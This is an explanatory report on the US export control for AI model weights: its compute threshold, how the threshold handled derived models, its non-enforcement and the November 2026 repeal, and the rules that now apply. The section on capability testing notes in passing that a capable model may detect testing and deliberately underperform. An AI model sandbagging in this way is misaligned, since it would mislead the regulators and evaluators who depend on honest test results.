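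The published models that took the most computation to train are not the most capable. By 2026 the best ones came from Chinese companies, which mostly build mixture-of-experts models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, published in July 2025, has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of Llama's total.

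Exact totals for the newest Chinese models are harder to find. But a model that used 40 billion weights per token would have to train on more than 400 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, over 25 times as many as Kimi K2 used. Chinese developers also have fewer chips. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China and 72 per cent to the United States. Chinese open models are therefore unlikely to have passed the threshold by the end of 2026.

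Elon Musk said in August 2025 that the American company xAI would publish Grok 3 in about six months, but it is unclear whether it did. If so, Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, would be the first published model for which the Note 1 allowance mattered.

### The Note 2 figure in late 2026

The Note 2 figure depends on a benchmark ranking of published models. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, now provides a suitable ranking. But the tests behind such scores vary in quality. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October, verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

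The next step is to estimate how many operations the best published methods would need to match the leading open model. Suppose that model uses 40 billion weights per token and its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens, well above Kimi K2 on both counts:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^24 operations

If the developer also described its methods, the Note 2 figure could not exceed this, because those methods would be enough to reproduce the model. Even if reinforcement learning doubled the total, the figure would be 1.4 × 10^25, far below 10^26. Note 2 would still not have exempted any closed model, and the Note 1 allowance would have stayed at its fixed minimum of 2.5 × 10^25. Publishing Grok 3 would not have changed this, because Note 2 depends on the most capable published model and newer open models had overtaken Grok 3.

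An exporter might have argued for a much higher figure. Since BIS did not want later improvements in methods to lower the figure, a company could have claimed that no improvement since January 2025 should count, even for new models. With sixfold yearly gains for two years, matching the open model by the old methods would take:

36 × (7.2 × 10^24) ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 operations

If Epoch AI's estimate is right, Note 2 would then have exempted Claude Opus 4, but not Grok 3 or Grok 4. The Note 1 allowance would have risen to 6.5 × 10^25. But with threefold yearly gains, the figure would be only 6.5 × 10^25 and nothing would change. The argument is weak because BIS asked for "the most efficient" published methods, but it shows how much could have depended on an efficiency estimate that researchers disagree about.

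### The gap between open and closed models

In late 2026, the best closed models were still more powerful than the best open ones, as BIS had judged in January 2025. Mantell and Stewart estimated that in cybersecurity the best open-weight model was about level with the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. By that estimate, a licence requirement that kept a closed model's weights from a hacker would have delayed the hacker by about half a year, until a similar open model was available to download. The delay may be longer or shorter in biology, which worried BIS just as much.

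BIS had also decided that the benefits of open weights "currently" outweighed the risks, but newer open models weakened the case for that judgement. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, attacked six versions of Firefox. It analyzed security patches that had not yet reached users, identified the flaws they fixed, and built working attacks for about $1,000 each. The rule would not have covered GLM 5.3, because its weights are public and it would probably have fallen below 10^26 operations anyway.

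### Compute thresholds and capability tests

Regulators can count operations much more easily than they can test models, and developers know the total in advance. Epoch AI's database holds more than 3,700 models, and by mid-2025 Epoch had placed 33 of them at or above 10^25 operations. A threshold at that level would have let officials concentrate on less than 1 per cent of the models in the database.

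These are good reasons to use compute as a first filter, followed by tests. BIS instead used it as the deciding test for most closed models, and 10^26 was a poor threshold for either purpose. A first filter should have a low threshold, because testers can clear the harmless models it catches, but nobody will test a dangerous model it misses. A threshold of 10^25 would probably have covered most of the Claude models that Kaplan described, though Kaplan also wrote that "in many cases" they had used considerably less than 10^26.

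As chips become cheaper, more companies can afford any given number of operations, so Epoch AI warned that regulators would have to raise their thresholds over time or deal with a large number of models. But better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. A regulator would probably have to accept a longer list of models and make the first round of tests quick.

BIS feared that AI would help non-experts develop weapons. A count of operations is at best indirect evidence of that risk, and capability tests measure it more directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a simulation in which novices attempt the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. Testers measure how much the model raises the success rate.

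Good tests are scarce. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy argued in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role that governments and companies expected of them. A trial with human novices takes time and money. A poor result may only mean that the testers failed to bring out what the model can do, and a capable model may detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. An exporter that ran its own tests would have a strong incentive to get a poor result.

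Derived models make testing harder, because a test result applies to only one set of weights. Fine-tuning can add a dangerous skill or remove a safeguard within hours, so a company that updated its model every week would need a new test every week. A regulator could let a derived model keep its parent's test result until further training passed a set number of operations, and require an earlier test if the training data concerned pathogens or hacking. Tests would also treat distilled students more fairly than Technical Note 3 did, because the result would depend on how much a student had learned that could help a weapons programme, whatever the size of its teacher or the number of tokens it trained on.

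In late 2026 the leading laboratories were discussing a third measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that they agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computation, so it would have reflected the progress that BIS's threshold missed. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. It doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, through which models learn much of their skill at science and programming. Fine-tuning on a small set of a stronger model's answers also happens after loss is measured, so a limit on pretraining loss would miss most distillation.

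## Why was the rule withdrawn, and what governs model weights now?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) abandoned the rule before anyone had applied its threshold, or its provisions on derived models, to a real export. The dispute that ended the rule was mostly about chips, and BIS did not mention weights in its reasons. ECCN 4E091 stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months, until BIS removed it on 19 November 2026.

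### The objections

The Washington Times (2025) reported that the semiconductor industry "vehemently opposed" the plans. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips concerned, publicly called the rule misguided. Microsoft asked the new administration to drop the limits on how many chips countries outside the listed group could buy, but to keep the security requirements. TechRound, a technology news site, cites The Register as reporting that chip designers and cloud platforms lobbied for months, warning that tight limits would drive customers to Chinese suppliers.

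Foreign governments disliked that the rule ranked them. Only ten of the European Union's 27 member states were listed countries, and the European Commission complained that the rule restricted chip sales to the other 17.

Most of this applies only partly to weights. BIS had left API access open, so American developers would have lost only customers who insisted on holding the weights of the very largest closed models. In one respect, the warning about lost customers seems stronger for weights than for chips, because customers can switch more easily. A bank in India that could not get an American closed model could download a Chinese open one the same day, whereas a chip buyer who turns to a Chinese supplier has to find one with enough chips to sell.

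The diplomatic complaint applied to weights in full, because the same list of 18 partners determined who could receive them.

Some critics objected to the control on weights itself, including the Cato Institute in its public comment. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, called the attempt to police weights on servers around the world "a classic central-planning overreach" and said it drove allied governments to negotiate with foreign hardware suppliers. Gayed names no such government, and a control on weights would give a government little reason to buy different chips.

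The public had until 15 May 2025 to comment on the rule, but BIS announced its decision to withdraw it on 13 May. Any comments about model weights that developers and open-model advocates submitted after that came too late to affect the decision.

### The case for keeping the control on weights

The rule had some supporters. Anthropic urged stronger export controls on advanced chips, according to The Washington Times, and TechRound mentions "a few security voices" who backed the rule and lost the debate. The law firm Jenner & Block wrote in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* that the rule aimed to limit adversaries' access to what they need to build and train advanced AI, and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. The firm thought the concerns behind the rule were as pressing after the withdrawal as before.

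Those aims mainly concern chips. BIS had justified controlling weights differently, arguing that a single theft could permanently give a hostile group an advanced model's capabilities. That reason did not depend on national ceilings for chips, so in principle BIS could have dropped the ceilings and kept ECCN 4E091.

Keeping the control on weights without the country tiers would have taken some redrafting. The control used the list of partners from the chip provisions, its only license exception also covered chips, and its storage conditions came from the guidelines for validated end users. Removing only the tiers would have left a worldwide license requirement for weights, with no easy way to export them even to London or Tokyo. BIS could have written a new exception for weights, but the new administration had promised a simpler rule.

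### The announcement of 13 May 2025

In its press release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS gave three reasons for withdrawing the rule: its requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new regulation, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". In another statement, which Jenner & Block quote, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one.

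None of these reasons refers to weights, the threshold of 10^26 operations or derived models. Still, the complaint about complexity applies to the provisions on derived models more than to almost any other part of the rule, since even law firms disagreed about how to calculate the Note 1 allowance. Those provisions were unlikely to stifle innovation, because few developers would have come near the limits.

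According to the announcement, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS also planned to publish a regulation "formalizing the rescission" and to issue a replacement later. The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out that BIS gave no timetable and no indication of what the replacement would contain.

BIS issued three guidance documents the same day, listed in the law firm Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). One covered diversion of advanced chips, and another covered the risks of using Chinese advanced chips. The third, a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, is the most relevant to weights and still helps explain current law.

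### In force but not enforced

A press release cannot amend the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS had to publish a rule in the Federal Register to do that, and until it did, ECCN 4E091 and its notes remained law.

BIS wrote in the web version of the press release that the department had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF version that it had "initiated" one. The difference came up a year later in a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO whether the press release was a rule that the department should have sent to Congress. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the rescission process, and that the framework would stay in the Code until the process was complete.

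In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May, GAO accepted that the planned repeal was not yet a final action. But the order not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was final. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must submit a new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. GAO decided that the order met the definition of a rule and that Commerce therefore had to submit it.

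Commerce argued that it had only explained how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO answered that an agency may set priorities among violations, but that Commerce had suspended a whole regulation for everyone it covered. GAO said the suspended duties included getting authorization to export, reexport or transfer controlled weights, and the check that cloud providers were supposed to make on whether a customer could export a newly trained model. GAO also cited, against Commerce's argument, the department's own prediction of a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

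GAO cannot make an agency enforce a regulation, so the decision changed little in practice. But the law firm Pillsbury told clients that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect and that they should keep checking exports of advanced chips and covered weights against it. Its reasons were that the government has five years to bring a case under the export control statute, and that General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids people from dealing in items they know were exported illegally.

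Suppose that in March 2026 a US laboratory had sent a quantized copy of its closed model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, to a bank headquartered in India without a licence. The rule's text required one, and the government would have until March 2031 to bring a case. A contractor who knew the licence was missing and then fine-tuned the bank's copy might also have broken the law. The repeal did not clearly excuse either of them, because the rule was in force at the time. Still, a prosecution seems very unlikely. Both could cite a public announcement that the rule would not apply, and BIS would have to defend in court a regulation it had called ill-conceived.

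As a side effect, the order not to enforce the rule created an opening for chip sales to Chinese-headquartered companies operating outside China, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. About a year later, NTD reported, the Commerce Department issued guidance saying it would enforce the licence requirement for those sales. The law firm Miller & Chevalier likewise reported that in May 2026 BIS reminded exporters of the requirements that predated the diffusion rule. Model weights had no such earlier requirement, so no control specific to them replaced ECCN 4E091.

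### The formal repeal

BIS needed two attempts to repeal the rule. Its entry in the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda described a plan to rescind "portions" of the framework and replace them with something more streamlined, which suggests it meant to keep some parts. On 26 February 2026, BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations. It withdrew that rule on 13 March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). BIS never published the text, so it is not known whether the rule would have kept any control on weights.

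The second attempt to rescind the diffusion rule succeeded. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) in the Federal Register on 19 November 2026, and it took effect that day. Most of it concerns chips in foreign data centres. The last item in BIS's summary is the formal rescission of the diffusion rule, which BIS said "has never been enforced".

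The law firm Morrison Foerster confirms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that BIS removed ECCN 4E091, along with most of the rest of the framework. Gayed lists the other provisions on weights that went with it:

- section 734.9(l), which brought models trained abroad on US-controlled chips under US jurisdiction
- the licence requirement for weights in section 742.6
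- red flag 28, on cloud customers who might export a model
- License Exception AIA
- the definition of "model weights"
- the framework for validated data-centre operators, which had included the security guidelines and the fine-tuning limit

ECCN 4E091 and its notes are therefore no longer part of the Commerce Control List. The notes included the Note 1 allowance, the comparison with published models and the treatment of teacher and student models. No other provision of the EAR now depends on counting a model's training operations in this way.

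According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept two parts of the framework: a license exception for companies that make advanced chips, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips, in section 734.9(h). In the example of the Swiss company that trains a model in Zurich, the company's Taiwanese chips are therefore still subject to US export law, but training the model on them no longer makes the model subject to it.

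BIS says it never enforced the rule, so the provisions on derived models never led to an enforcement case about a fine-tuned, merged or distilled model. BIS keeps individual licence applications confidential, so outsiders cannot rule out that a developer applied for one in the first months of 2025, although no company had to comply yet.

### What applies to weights today

Closed weights made in the United States are still subject to the EAR. Their own entry is gone and no other entry describes the weights of a general-purpose model, so they probably belong in EAR99, the residual class. (A model built specifically for military use could fall under a different entry or under the separate munitions controls.) EAR99 items seldom need a licence, so the number of operations and the location of a customer's headquarters generally no longer matter.

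Classification has become simple for most derived models. A fine-tuned, quantized or pruned copy of an ordinary closed model is EAR99, like the original. An adapter is probably EAR99 too, whether or not it counts as a model. A student model does not inherit its teacher's classification.

| Case | Under the January 2025 rule, if BIS had enforced it | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed US model of 2 × 10^26 operations, sent to a bank headquartered in India | Licence needed; BIS presumes denial | Normally no licence |
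| Quantized or fine-tuned copy of that model, same customer | Licence needed; BIS presumes denial | Normally no licence |
| Closed student with a count of 2.31 × 10^26, mostly from its teacher, same customer | Licence needed; BIS presumes denial | Normally no licence |
| Closed model of 2 × 10^26 operations, trained in Zurich on US-controlled chips, same customer | Licence needed; BIS presumes denial | Normally outside the EAR |
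| Closed US model of 5 × 10^25 operations, sent to a company barred from receiving any item under the EAR | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Published model of any size | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |

Foreign staff also face fewer restrictions. Under the rule, a visiting Chinese researcher at a US laboratory would have needed a licence to work with controlled weights, but now normally does not.

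The analysis is also simpler for a French company that fine-tunes a US closed model and sells the result to India. The de minimis rule counts only US content that would itself need a licence for the destination. EAR99 weights normally need no licence for India, so the French model contains no controlled content and is probably outside the EAR, even if nearly all its value comes from the US model.

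The remaining limits, which also apply to EAR99 items, come mostly from part 744 of the EAR, which restricts exports according to who will receive an item and what they will do with it. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the recipient will use the weights for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, for certain missiles, or for military intelligence in China and some other countries. "Knowledge" includes being aware that such a use is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge if the exporter deliberately avoided finding out.

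Part 744 also contains the Entity List, which names companies and institutions that cannot receive some or all items subject to the EAR without a licence. BIS added the Chinese developer Zhipu, now known as Z.AI, in January 2025. An American laboratory needs a licence to send Z.AI the weights of even a small closed model, but Z.AI can freely download any American model whose weights are published.

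These controls are in some ways better targeted than ECCN 4E091. A closed model fine-tuned to design pathogens needs a licence if the exporter knows it is meant for a weapons programme, even if its developer used only 10^22 operations, which was far below the threshold in the 2025 control. However, part 744 depends on what the exporter knows, and the exporter usually knows nothing in the cases that had worried BIS, where somebody steals the weights or passes them on after a harmless-looking sale. Part 744 also does not require the recipient of an ordinary closed model to store it securely. The cap on how fast weights could leave a server and the vetting of staff disappeared along with License Exception AIA.

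### The guidance on training models

In its policy statement of 13 May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) determined that access to advanced chips for training AI models could support military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction in Macau or the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5, which include China. Under part 744, an export or service connected with such training may therefore need a licence if a company knows that the model will be used for either purpose.

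The test differs from the one in ECCN 4E091 in two ways that matter for derived models. It has no minimum number of operations, so fine-tuning a published model for an afternoon could be enough. It also applies whether the finished model is open or closed, because it restricts the chips and the people who help, not the weights. A cloud company that knows a customer is adapting an open model for a Chinese intelligence agency may need a licence to provide the chips, even though anyone may download the model.

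Law firms read the guidance as increasing companies' duty to investigate customers. A&O Shearman warned that companies that fail to do so may face larger penalties. Morrison Foerster described a trade-off in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. Companies took on more checks against US adversaries but could work more freely with countries that the diffusion rule would have limited.

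The guidance still allowed a Chinese company with no known military connection to rent advanced chips in another country and train whatever it liked. Since 2009, BIS had held that providing computing power remotely is not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* argued that the drafters of ECCN 4E091 had tried to close this gap by presuming that some cloud services would lead to an illegal export of weights, and that the rescission had reopened it. That is somewhat too strong, since red flag 28 told providers to ask about a customer's plans and did not presume the answer. But the red flag was the closest thing to a restriction on Chinese customers training models in the cloud, and BIS stopped enforcing it.

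### The November 2026 control on computing power

BIS returned to this problem in the rule that repealed the framework. A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million in total processing performance, the same score BIS uses for chip quotas. The requirement also applies if a data centre abroad starts serving such customers after receiving the chips.

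This is a different way to keep advanced models from Chinese developers. Under the 2025 rule, BIS would have controlled a model based on the number of operations used to train it. It now restricts the rented chips instead of the finished model. In its press release on the November rule, BIS mentioned chips and servers but not weights.

The limit is low for a company that wants to train a very large model from scratch, but generous for one that wants to build on somebody else's. With the chips in the earlier cost estimate, which score about 15,800 each, the threshold is equivalent to:

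12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a Chinese company using 760 of them could perform about 3 × 10^17 a second. The time it would need depends on the task.

| Task | Operations | Time on 760 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model at the old threshold | 10^26 | About 10 years |
| Use up the fixed Note 1 allowance | 2.5 × 10^25 | About 2.6 years |
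| Repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 4 months |
| Train a model with 200 billion weights on 155 billion tokens of another model's answers | 1.9 × 10^23 | About a week |

The last row uses the estimate for the distillation campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. A company that already has a good base model could therefore copy much from a better one without reaching the threshold. It might also run separate fine-tuning jobs in several data centres, because BIS adds up the computing power of different sites only if they are linked. Using newer chips with higher scores would reduce the number of chips needed, but would not much reduce the total computing power.

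The control also works through exports of chips to foreign data centres. It does not obviously cover the case for which BIS wrote red flag 28, in which a foreign company's American subsidiary trains a model in the United States and then sends the weights to its parent. The subsidiary can now normally export the weights without a licence, unless the parent is on the Entity List or part 744 applies for some other reason.

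Distillation through an API remains largely outside export law. BIS has long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they cannot download it and do not receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology. Wiley thinks the November rule narrows this position for the use of advanced chips but does not overturn it. None of the changes Morrison Foerster lists deals with a customer who trains a model on the answers it buys.

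BIS issued the November rule as another interim final rule and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so it may still change. Congress could also act. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban exports of AI technology and intellectual property to China, worded broadly enough to cover closed weights of any size. Under such a ban, exporters would not have to count operations, but someone would still have to decide how much of an American model a foreign one can contain before it counts as American technology.
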